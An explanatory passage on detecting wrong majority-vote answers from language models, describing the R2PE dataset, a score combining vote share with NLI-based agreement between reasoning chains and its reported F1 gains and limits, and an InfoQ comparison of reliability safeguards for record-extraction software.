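A single confidence score can also combine agreement and reasoning. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025), Xu, Diao and colleagues tried to predict when a majority answer is wrong. Their dataset, R2PE, contains about 38,300 cases from eight question sets. Each case has five chains from an older model such as GPT-3.5-turbo or Gemini Pro.

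The score is the average of two numbers. The first is the vote share, rescaled so that four votes out of five count as 0.6 and five as 1. The second measures whether the chains support or contradict one another. For each pair of chains, a natural language inference model finds, for each sentence in one chain, the sentence in the other that best supports it. The pair's score is the support score of the least supported sentence. If the average of the two numbers is below zero, the system predicts that the answer is wrong.

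In one example, the question is the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four chains answered "American" and one gave the correct answer, "Canadian". The vote strongly favored the wrong answer, but the chains gave conflicting information about who the actor was, and the combined score was below zero.

The combined score detected wrong answers better than the vote count alone, raising F1 by an average of 5.1 points. F1 balances how many wrong answers a method catches against how many of its warnings are correct. The gain was 9.8 points on 2WikiMultihop, where a question requires several linked facts, and 3.5 points on the competition problems in MATH. On a measure that covers all possible cut-offs, the average gain was about 3 points, so the choice of cut-off may explain part of the F1 result. F1 also doesn't measure how many questions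 would go unanswered.

This method checks whether the chains are consistent with each other, not whether any step is correct, so five chains that misread the question in the same way would get a high score.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) compares six safeguards for software that extracts records. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy, much as the plain vote added nothing in the arithmetic tests. Fixed rules outperformed paid models as checkers, and the quality of the first extraction limited the final number of usable records. InfoQ advises developers to replace generated values with direct look-ups where they can, and to fix a weak extraction step before adding more checks.
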